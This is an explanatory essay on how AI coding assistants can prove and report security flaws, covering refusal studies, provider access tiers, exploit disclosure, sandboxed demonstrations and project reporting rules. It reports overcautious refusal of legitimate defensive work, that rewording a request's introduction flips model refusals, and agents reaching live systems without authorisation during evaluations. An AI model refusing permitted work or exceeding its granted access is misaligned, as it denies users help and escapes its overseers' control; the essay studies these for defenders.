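Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refused to help students at a competition where teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students sent 2,390 requests, all legitimate, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The models refused 12.2% of them, including 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

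Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have been more likely to mention permission when they were asking for something risky, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers sent the requests again without those statements.

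These models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. A student who was refused could rephrase the request or do the work by hand, so the 12.2% figure doesn't measure how much security work went undone.

Newer models still block harmless requests at times. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Code refused to discuss new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but OpenAI has also warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, may flag legitimate work by mistake (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

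### The case for refusing

An assistant can't tell who owns a folder of code by reading it. OpenAI gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a responsible developer or someone preparing an attack.

The user's explanation isn't enough to decide whether an assistant should help. Linder and colleagues tested two versions of a request to download every file in a company's cloud storage whose name suggested a password or key, then delete the access logs. The versions differed only in their introduction, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other. An attacker who learns which introduction leads to a refusal can leave it out.

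Providers can respond by checking the user instead of the code. For a live website, they could also ask the user to publish a random string on the site before the assistant attacks it. This would show that the user controls the site, although an intruder who had already broken in could pass the same check. Proof of ownership is not a useful test for an open-source library, because anyone may have a copy and a company that relies on the library has good reason to test it. Even if the user is honest, the exploit could still endanger everyone else who uses the library.

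Another objection is that exploits which once took rare skill become easy to build. OpenAI reports that in its own assessments, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. Few people could do that unaided. But if changing the number in an invoice's web address opens someone else's invoice, anyone can exploit that flaw, so refusing to demonstrate it protects nobody.

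Linder and colleagues argue that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the most capable attackers can develop their own tools. If so, making exploits easier to write might mostly add weaker attackers, whom ordinary defences often stop. That possibility is not very reassuring, because a capable group can also use an assistant to do in a day what used to take it a month.

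Defenders also benefit when flaws are easier to find. Mosk found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms that were barred from using the model. The companies with early access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is good evidence for giving defenders a model that finds flaws, but it doesn't show that they needed the exploits.

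Refusing individual requests is also less effective against patient attackers than casual ones, because a patient attacker can divide an exploit into many small questions that each look innocent. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings can't catch this because each rating applies to a single request, and they recommend that providers also monitor sequences of requests.

The remaining objection is that even if the user is honest, the team may keep the exploit in a ticket or a shared folder, where someone else may find it. How much this matters depends on how easily such material leaks and what attackers do with it.

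### Whether attacks follow public exploits

Attackers concentrate on flaws that have public exploits. FIRST, the association that publishes CVSS, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to target a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. To build its third version, Jacobs and colleagues matched 192,035 vulnerabilities with reports from networks of attack sensors around the world. In December 2022, the sensors recorded activity against almost 8,000 of the vulnerabilities, or about 4%. Among vulnerabilities included in Metasploit, a popular toolkit of ready-made exploits, the share was 60.5%.

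Much published exploit code seems to go unused. Jacobs and colleagues counted 24,133 vulnerabilities with published code, but their sensors had recorded attacks on only 12,243 vulnerabilities, with or without such code, since mid-2016. Even if all 12,243 had published code, almost half of the vulnerabilities with code would have had no recorded attack.

None of this shows that publishing an exploit causes attacks, because the attacks may come first. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, a November 2026 paper on vulnerability timelines, cites Charrier and Weiner, who tracked 138 vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2023 and that attackers exploited. Attackers used 97 of them as zero-days, meaning before defenders had a fix, so exploit code published later can't have started those attacks.

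It may still have helped them spread. In data from 11 million computers, Bilge and Dumitras found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks increased by up to 100,000 times. But a disclosure usually releases a description, a patch and sometimes an exploit at about the same time. Householder and colleagues found that half of the public exploits they studied appeared within two days of the date they measured from, although the average was 91 days because some took much longer. When all of these appear in the same week, it's hard to tell which one the attackers needed.

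A serious flaw in popular software also attracts researchers and criminals independently. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) reports that attackers had exploited 93% of the critical vulnerabilities traded in criminal markets, compared with 62% of the less severe ones. Researchers presumably also find critical flaws more interesting, so their exploits and criminals' attacks could often involve the same flaws even if criminals never read the researchers' code.

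The measurements could exaggerate the link. A typical sensor detects an attack only if someone has written a rule for it, which is probably easier when an exploit is public. Attacks that use private exploits would then be more likely to go unnoticed. The sensors also can't distinguish a criminal from a researcher trying out new code, although Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the activity.

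Dates are another problem. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) used the first appearance of exploits in attack toolkits and on a threat-sharing site to estimate when they became available, because the sources didn't record when the exploits were written. An error of two weeks could reverse the apparent order of an exploit and an attack. EPSS scores can't resolve the question either, because the scoring model takes public exploit code as an input, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains. A high score after publication may therefore reflect only the publication.

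Mosk's study comes closer to a test, because Project Glasswing suddenly increased the number of flaws that some companies disclosed. The number of these companies' vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to 26 other large firms outside China. The number that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws, so more exploits don't automatically lead to more attacks.

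Anthropic chose the companies. The programme changed how many flaws they found, but not whether anyone published an exploit for a given flaw. The figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling. Three months is also a short time if users are slow to install updates.

A public exploit is a good warning sign of attacks, and a reliable exploit in a popular toolkit probably causes some of them, but nobody has established how many. The average effect hardly matters to the invoicing team, because one dishonest customer with the right search text could do all the damage.

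### How evidence escapes

Ordinary development work can leak evidence. Suppose the invoicing service is open source and the assistant has just written the failing test and the repair. If it saves them to the public repository with the message "Add missing ownership check to invoice download", it tells every reader what is wrong with the live service. A vaguer message helps a little, but the new condition in the query still reveals the flaw.

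A pull request includes discussion alongside the change. A reviewer may ask how serious the problem is, and someone may reply with the exact steps to exploit it. People following the project may get all of this by email, and deleting the page afterwards doesn't delete those emails.

Developers can easily forget that build logs may expose an exploit. Many projects run their tests automatically on every proposed change, and the failing invoice test prints the address it requested or the text it received. In a public project, anyone may be able to read the log. If the build also saves files from failed runs, it could publish `short.bin` next to the AddressSanitizer report pointing to line 90 of the parser.

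Even in a private project, more people may read a ticket than the author expects, including contractors, support staff and former colleagues whose accounts still work. The conversation with the assistant also contains a copy of the exploit. Anthropic generally requires users of its programme for security professionals to let it retain their data, so that it can look for misuse.

*How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) measured how much an attacker could learn from Firefox's public development. Security fixes entered the public code before users received them in the next release. The researchers simulated an attacker who used patch descriptions and the bug tracker to pick out likely security fixes, then examined them until they found a real one. Over a 232-day period for Firefox 3.5, the attacker gained 219 extra days of knowing about a flaw that users couldn't yet patch. The total period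 of exposure was about ten times as long as without the attack.

Firefox's procedures may have changed a great deal since 2011, and the tools for reading patches certainly have. The simulated attacker had to choose which changes to examine first because examining them all took too long. A current model could read every change, so hiding a security fix among hundreds of routine ones probably gives less protection than it used to.

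### Keeping the evidence back

The invoicing team can avoid most of this exposure by working on a private branch, a separate copy of the code that only a few people can see. The assistant puts the test and the repair there, and the automatic build runs on a machine with private logs. The team deploys the repair before publishing anything. Since the service runs as a single copy, the flaw is gone by the time the test is public.

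A library's maintainers have to publish a fix so that users can get the corrected code, but attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw, then try to exploit it before users update. The maintainers can still delay publishing the input that reproduces the flaw, any exploit and the detailed report, so that attackers have to work out how to trigger the flaw themselves. With strong models that may take hours instead of weeks, so the delay protects users less than it used to.

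Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix and issues a security advisory, mainly to protect people who are slow to update Firefox. In 2026 it made an exception and released twelve of the reports behind its recent fixes, including some of the test cases described earlier. Mozilla cited the extraordinary interest in its work with AI models and the urgency of getting other projects to try the same methods. It also hoped the reports would give outsiders reason to believe its claims.

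Secrecy makes those claims harder to check, which was Schneier's complaint about Project Glasswing. It can also leave users with no reliable way to tell whether they are vulnerable, so they may turn to false exploits like those for React2Shell. Maintainers can help by publishing a list of affected versions or a small program that checks for them, which is often all a user needs to decide whether to update.

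A long delay also lets working exploits accumulate into a collection worth stealing. Mosk notes that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Anyone who stored working exploits for even a fraction of those flaws would have to guard them carefully. Not writing an exploit is safer than keeping one secret for months, particularly if a crash or a failing test has already persuaded the maintainers.

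### Harm from running a demonstration

A demonstration can do damage even if no attacker obtains it. If an honest tester tries the search-page attack on the live service, the page may display real invoices from businesses that never agreed to the test. Other attack text could change or delete records. The team would then have to deal with a data breach or restore a backup.

Tests that crash a program are no safer. Uploading `short.bin` to the live attachment page might stop the process that handles every customer's documents. A test for input that slows the program ties up the computer, which other services may share.

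A test copy prevents these problems only if it has no access to live systems. Developers often make one by copying the live settings, which may include passwords for the real database, the email service and the card payment processor. An exploit that gained control of the test copy could then reach all of them. The payment processor and the cloud provider haven't agreed to a test, and the invoicing team can't give permission on their behalf.

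For this reason the team should use made-up customers and passwords that work nowhere else, and block the test machine from connecting to other computers. A limit on time and memory stops a runaway test. The demonstration should have a small goal, such as reading the invoice marked "ONLY-FOR-B", and stop once it has done so. If the team must check the live service, it can use two accounts of its own and try to download one planted invoice, without touching anyone else's data.

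Blocking connections to other machines protects them better than an instruction such as "attack only the test copy", because the assistant may misunderstand which machine is which. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advises approved security users to use environments without access to sensitive live systems or the open internet, and to test the barriers regularly. It also recommends listing the systems and actions that the user has authorised, enforcing the list through the agent's permissions, and reviewing risky actions before they run.

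AI companies have made these mistakes themselves. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Both companies let ordinary users look for and fix flaws in their code, but reserve most exploit writing for people they have vetted.

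Anthropic divides the work it blocks into two groups. It treats the first, which includes writing ransomware, as almost always malicious. In its rules for Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic places exploiting vulnerabilities in the second group, which it calls high-risk dual use. Claude blocks this work by default too, but security professionals can apply for access to some of it. Reviewing code, patching known problems and triaging security alerts require no approval.

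Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced a single level of access with three on 6 October 2026. OpenAI has had two levels since August, under the name Daybreak:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Triage and validation of vulnerabilities, malware analysis, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Exploit development and authorised attacks on the organisation's own systems | Organisations only, with up to 75 users |
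| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, with up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing | Organisations and individuals |

An independent maintainer of an open-source library can therefore apply to OpenAI for help with a full exploit. At Anthropic, the same person can get help validating a flaw, but only organisations can get help developing exploits. Anthropic also bans some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything the user says is malicious.

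Neither company relies on proof that the user owns a particular piece of code. Anthropic checks applicants' identity and asks organisations to confirm that they have security controls such as multi-factor authentication. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Work for clients requires separate approval. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a phishing-resistant login method and no longer allows long-lived access keys, which a thief could use to access the model.

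OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* limits approved users to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them from passing their access on to customers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A vetted employee can still lie about a target or lose control of an account. But OpenAI knows whose account it is, so it has a better chance of stopping the misuse than it would with an anonymous user.

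Daybreak Blue, the lower level of access, makes little difference to requests for advanced attacks. OpenAI tested its models on an internal set of requests that included chaining several exploits together and getting around a login. With the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate system that screens requests, it completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

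The 1.5% figure measures how often the standard model responded to requests chosen to be the kind OpenAI doesn't want ordinary users to make. It doesn't measure how often the model blocks a failing test for an access rule, or whether the exploits worked, so it doesn't show on its own that the model is useless for security.

OpenAI took the same approach with Astra in September, limiting its most advanced security features to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November the company made a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, available to Daybreak Red customers.

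Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but it says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. A developer with an unrepaired flaw in a live service shouldn't wait that long for an exploit. Each of the three flaws in the invoicing service takes only a few lines of code to repair, and the assistant can write them on the day it raises the warning.

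## Choosing the evidence and writing the warning

A developer has to believe a warning before accepting the repair that comes with it. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the developer is likely to doubt, and an assistant can waste a lot of effort proving something the developer already accepts.

### A procedure for choosing

1. If users' data may be exposed now, warn the developer immediately and prove the flaw afterwards.
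2. Work out which claim the developer is likeliest to doubt: that the flaw exists, that an attacker can reach it, or that harm follows.
3. Choose the cheapest safe evidence that settles that doubt. If the repair costs less than the evidence, offer the repair.
4. Set a time limit before starting.
5. Report what the attempt covered, what it left out and how it ended.

If the invoicing service is live, the assistant can first say that it suspects the invoice download is missing an ownership check, that it hasn't confirmed this, and that the team could switch off the download until they know more. While the assistant writes the test, someone on the team can search the access logs for customers who opened other businesses' invoices. The logs may also show whether any invoices have already leaked, which a test can't show.

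These are plausible choices for the second and third steps:

| Suspected flaw | Likeliest doubt | Cheapest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | "Only our staff can open that page" | A search for O'Reilly from an ordinary customer's test account |
| Invoice download | "Something else must check the owner" | A failing test that uses the customer's web address |
| Attachment parser | "What could anyone do with that?" | None at first, because adding the length check takes less time than finding out |

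If the assistant can't guess what the developer doubts, it can ask. A developer who already knows that the code doesn't check the owner doesn't need a test to believe the warning.

Google Cloud's *Scan and verify* offers a good model for the time limit. It explains how to use CodeMender, Google's security agent, which tries to exploit suspected flaws in a sandbox. The user can limit an attempt to, say, 15 or 30 minutes. If time runs out before CodeMender confirms the flaw, the finding stays "OPEN" rather than becoming "DISMISSED". There is no limit by default, which would be a poor choice for an assistant that holds back a warning until the attempt ends. Fifteen minutes is probably enough while a developer waits, and the assistant can keep trying after sending the warning.

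The final report should include failed attempts. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, wants AI-assisted reports to disclose which tools the agent could use, how many runs and retries it made, and whether anything besides the model's own reasoning verified the finding. A crash on one attempt in 200 is as real as a crash on the only attempt, but it may depend on conditions the assistant hasn't identified.

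### Twenty warnings, five of them real

Suppose the assistant has 20 suspicions about a service. It can send them all as hedged prose, send them all with a test and its result, or send only the ones it has proved. Every input in this comparison is an assumption:

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Real flaws among the 20 warnings | 5 |
| Time to investigate a warning in hedged prose | 30 minutes |
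| Chance that a developer investigates an unproved real flaw and wrongly dismisses it | 20% |
| One-off work to make the service testable | 60 minutes |
| Real flaws for which the assistant gets a failing test | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms for which it gets a misleading failing test | 1 of 15 |
| Time to check a failing test, with the right verdict every time | 10 minutes |
| Time to investigate a warning whose test passed | 20 minutes |
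| Cost of a developer's time | $80 an hour |

When the assistant attaches a test to every warning, four tests fail and 16 pass. The passing tests don't prove the code is secure, but they save the developer some work by showing what the assistant tried.

| What the developer receives | Developer minutes | Real flaws missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 as hedged prose | 20 × 30 = 600 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 |
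| All 20 with a checked test | 60 + 4 × 10 + 16 × 20 = 420 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Only the four with a failing test | 60 + 4 × 10 = 100 | 2 |

Here, tests take less of the developer's time than hedged prose and miss fewer flaws. They would take more time than prose if the setup needed more than four hours. They would still miss fewer flaws, so even a day of setup might be worthwhile for a service that holds valuable data.

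Withholding the unproved warnings saves another 320 minutes, or $427, but misses 1.6 more flaws on average. It is therefore the cheapest policy only if a missed flaw costs less than about $267. Few security flaws cost that little. In the earlier example, the failed uploads cost $1,800 and the invoice leak cost $20,000.

The other assumption that can reverse this result is the share of real flaws the assistant can prove. If it could prove all five, withholding unproven warnings would miss none of them. But if a missed flaw costs $2,000, the assistant would have to prove about 95% of real flaws before withholding paid off. The assumed rate of three in five is close to what PoVSmith and AnyPoC achieved. The best models now do better on benchmarks, but they don't reach 95% on CyberGym.

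Five real flaws in 20 warnings may be too few for current tools. In May 2026, outside reviewers accepted about nine in ten of Mythos Preview's most serious findings. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* reports that only 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. Claude Code was right 22% of the time on flaws like the one in the invoice download, and 5% of the time on SQL injection. However, Semgrep tested 2025 models and sells a competing scanner. If 15 of the 20 warnings were real and the assistant could still prove only three in five of them, withholding the rest would hide six real flaws. As a model gets better at finding flaws, withholding unproven warnings hides more of them, unless the model also gets better at proving them.

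Developers who receive too many warnings may stop reading them, so it makes sense to put the proved ones first. A developer who has only 100 minutes will then find the same three flaws as under the withholding policy, and can check the other 16 warnings later. This works inside a team, but sending 16 unproved warnings to volunteers who maintain a library outside the team is much harder to justify, because they have to answer every report they receive.

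### Flaws that a test shows poorly

Suppose the assistant finds an access key for the team's email provider in a settings file. The developer will probably ask whether the key still works. Logging in with it would answer the question, but the assistant may not have permission to use the account. It's easier for the team to cancel the key and create a new one, whether or not the old one works. Deleting the line isn't enough, because the repository's history keeps a copy. The warning should give the file, the line and the key's last four characters, so that the owner can identify it. It shouldn't repeat the whole key, because then the ticket would leak it too.

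When a warning is about weak cryptography, the developer can see the algorithm's name in the code and will want to know what depends on it. curl's disclosure policy does not treat its use of MD5 and the old cipher DES as a vulnerability, since curl uses them only when a user chooses a protocol or option that requires them. Anthropic's security scanner, described below, lists MD5 as a problem only "in security paths". The best evidence is therefore a trace from the weak function forward to what it protects. If the invoicing service used MD5 to store passwords, the trace would end at the login page. If the service uses MD5 only to spot duplicate attachments, the assistant may have nothing to report.

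A test can show that a log entry is missing by downloading an invoice and searching the log. The harm comes later, when the team tries to find out what an attacker took in a break-in, and a test can't show that. The assistant can instead ask a question the team ought to be able to answer, such as which invoices customer A downloaded last Tuesday. If nobody can answer, the team has its evidence, and if the gateway keeps its own records, someone will point that out.

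Rare timing faults are harder to demonstrate. Suppose a customer can spend a credit note on an invoice, and the code first checks that the credit is unused and then marks it as used. Two requests sent at the same moment might both pass the check before either marks the credit, so the customer spends it twice. The assistant can write out this order of events and point to the lines involved. It can also force the order in a test by adding a pause between the check and the mark. If the credit is then spent twice, the test proves that nothing in the code prevents the fault, but not that the fault would ever happen without the pause, so the warning has to mention the pause.

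Some projects would reject a report of a timing fault without a reproducer. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, "if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable". That seems too strong, because kernel developers fixed many of syzbot's timing bugs without a reproducer, although not all of those were security bugs. The same document asks reporters to state any timing or code modifications that a bug depends on, so a test with a declared pause may well be acceptable.

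Configuration flaws depend on the live system, which may not use the file in the repository. If the assistant suspects that anyone can open the folder of uploaded attachments, someone on the team can place a harmless document there and try to open it without logging in. Other settings matter only in combination with an attack. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, which sets out stricter rules for the company's bug bounty, says GitHub closes reports of missing security headers (instructions that tell a browser to restrict what a page can do) unless they demonstrate an attack path. A warning about such a setting should name the attack the setting would stop.

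### Three versions of the invoice warning

The assistant can write the first version within a minute of noticing the flaw:

| Hedged prose | Comment |
|---|---|
| The invoice download may let one business open another's invoices. | The harm comes first, in words that anyone on the team understands. "May" is accurate because the assistant has run nothing. |
| I found no ownership check in `download_invoice` or the code that calls it. | This names the code to open. |
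| The gateway might add a check. I have not seen its configuration. | Whoever set up the gateway can probably settle this from memory. |
| I have not run the service. | Without this line, a busy reader could take the second line for a test result. |
| Should I write a test, or add the check now? | A developer who is already convinced can skip the test for now. |

There is no percentage, because the team has no calibration records to back one.

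The second version takes longer, but it suits a reviewer who can read the code and has no working copy of the service:

| Trace only | Comment |
|---|---|
| Any logged-in customer can apparently download any invoice. | "Apparently" marks a conclusion from reading. |
| `routes/invoices.py:31` takes the invoice number from the web address. | This is the source, and the customer controls it. |
| `routes/invoices.py:33` fetches the invoice with that number. The query doesn't mention the customer's business. | The flaw is something missing from this line, so the warning has to say what is missing. |
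| `routes/invoices.py:36` sends the invoice to the browser. | The path is complete, and nothing after the query stops the invoice. |
| I looked for an ownership check in these lines, in the login code and in the `Invoice` class, and found none. | A missing check needs this list as well as the path. |
| I read commit 4f2c9ab. I did not run the service or see the gateway configuration. | The commit keeps the line numbers meaningful. The trace leaves the same gap as the prose did. |

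The third version uses the test from earlier:

| Failing test | Comment |
|---|---|
| In a test copy of the service, customer A can download customer B's invoice. | The assistant has seen this happen, so there is no "may". "In a test copy" limits the claim. |
| To check, run `pytest tests/test_invoice_access.py`. It uses only made-up customers. | The developer can paste the command, and knows that it's safe. |
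| You should see `1 failed`, at the line `assert "ONLY-FOR-B" not in reply_a.text`. | The developer can confirm that the right line failed. |
| With the attached repair you should see `1 passed`. I ran both on commit 4f2c9ab. | This is the control run. |
| The rest of the test suite still passes with the repair. | The repair hasn't broken anything that the team tests for. |
| I assumed that nobody may see another business's invoices. Are there exceptions, such as accountants? | If the assumption is wrong, so is the test. |
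| I have not checked the live gateway, or whether anyone has used this flaw. | These are jobs for the team, and the second is urgent if the service is live. |

Ben Asher and colleagues recommend checking whether the original bug still occurs after the repair and whether the program still does its job. The test version is the longest of the three, but the developer knows by the end of the third line whether the warning is right about the code.

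An assistant that fails to reproduce a flaw needs different wording. For the credit note, it could write:

> I suspect that a customer can spend the same credit note twice, but I could not reproduce it. I sent 2,000 pairs of simultaneous requests to a test copy in 15 minutes, and each credit was spent only once. The code still seems to allow it because `credits.py:52` checks the credit, `credits.py:58` marks it as used, and I found no lock between them. The test copy handles one request at a time, but the live service may handle several. The next step would be to repeat the test on a copy with the live settings. The issue remains open.

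The sentence about the test copy is the most useful. If the test copy handles only one request at a time, two requests can't overlap, so the 2,000 attempts provide almost no evidence about the live service. A developer who read only "could not reproduce after 2,000 attempts" would have closed the ticket.

### What security products attach to a finding

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell agents that scan code and propose repairs, and their documentation describes quite different evidence. The companies wrote the documentation themselves, so it can't establish how good that evidence is.

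| Product | What comes with a finding | How the product checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Impact, location, reproduction steps, severity, recommended fix | Claude challenges its own findings in several stages |
| Claude Security plugin | Impact, exploit scenario, severity, confidence, recommendation | Separate agents review each finding |
| Codex Security | Criticality, validation status, and where available a patch, call path, logs and crash output | It tries to reproduce the flaw in OpenAI's container |
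| CodeMender | The result of a proof-of-concept exploit, and a patch | It runs the exploit on the customer's own machines |

Claude Security, formerly Claude Code Security, is in public beta for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists the fields of a finding and gives a web address that "returns someone else's order" as an example of a flaw the tool looks for. Its severity scale would rate the invoice download Medium, because an attacker needs a login and an invoice number. The scale rates a flaw Low if it "lacks a concrete demonstrated attack path" or if only someone at the computer could exploit it, so a developer who sees "Low" can't tell whether the flaw is minor or unproved. The list of fields doesn't include confidence, although Anthropic's *Claude Security* page says Claude assigns a confidence rating.

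The plugin version, which runs in a developer's own Claude Code session, documents its limits better. According to Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, when the developer scans one area at a time, the report includes a section on what the scan did and didn't examine. A separate file records the commit, the level of effort, whether the scan included unsaved work in progress, and how thoroughly the agents verified the findings. If the repaired code has no tests, the plugin includes a note about that with the patch.

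OpenAI's Codex Security, formerly Aardvark, provides the most detailed record of the run. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, it stores the commands it executed, their output and whether they succeeded. If it can't reproduce a flaw, the finding remains "unvalidated", and engineers can see what it tried. If the customer sets up a running copy of their program, the system can also test against that, which OpenAI's *Codex Security* announcement says can produce working proofs of concept. Developers can edit the threat model, the system's description of who might attack and where. If the search page is open only to staff, developers can record that once, and the system can take it into account in later scans.

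Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* claims that CodeMender's exploits "definitively prove exploitability", but an exploit proves this only for the copy of the code it ran on. CodeMender normally runs the exploit script again after the agent finishes, but an option lets users mark high-confidence findings as "verified" without that second run. A developer who receives a "verified" finding from a colleague should ask which setting the colleague used.

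Google also combines CodeMender with conventional fuzzing in a service for open-source projects, described in *From finding to fixing*. OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, then CodeMender works out the cause and writes a patch. The evidence exists before the language model is involved, so maintainers don't have to trust the model about whether the crash is real.

### What projects ask of AI-assisted reports

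A finding that suits a company's dashboard may be unwelcome in an open-source project's inbox. These are some current requirements:

| Project | Evidence it wants | What it doesn't want |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Exact version, reproducer or its status, triggering conditions, tested fix | Speculation about impact, formatted text |
| Django | Minimal working proof of concept, versions tested | Severity scores, long analysis, reports in bulk |
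| curl | Reproducer, version and preferably a patch | Long AI-generated explanations |
| GitHub's bug bounty | Working proof of concept with demonstrated impact | "This could lead to…" without showing that it does |

The maintainers all want something they can run. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise says that patches and proof-of-concept code matter more than ever. Stenberg explains on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that maintainers need a reproducer in any case, both to understand the bug and to turn into a test for the fix, so a reporter who omits it leaves that work to them. In his view, reporters who can't write the short human introduction he asks for don't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

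The projects disagree about whether reporters should assess harm. GitHub considers a report incomplete unless it shows what an attacker could achieve. Django, a Python framework for building websites, asks reporters not to decide whether an issue is a vulnerability. Its security team will decide that, and it says "extensive upfront analysis makes triage slower, not faster". GitHub pays for reports, so it can reasonably expect more work from the reporter. Django's volunteers presumably trust their own judgement of severity more than a stranger's, which makes sense given how often models overrate it. An assistant preparing a report for Django should therefore leave out any severity rating from a scanner.

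Secrecy rules have started to change too. The kernel's developers tell reporters to treat any bug found with AI as public, since several researchers often find the same one on the same day. The reporter should still keep the reproducer out of the public message and mention that maintainers can ask for it. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on GitHub. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but his team is overloaded and hopes more people will help.

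Some projects also require reporters to say how they used AI. Django asks which tools a reporter used and for what, and closes without reply any report that looks like unverified AI output. Its policy includes a note instructing AI tools to point out any part of the report that might break the rules. They must also finish with a short paragraph on the meaning of life according to Monty Python and their position on P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. That paragraph presumably helps the team recognise reports that nobody read before sending.
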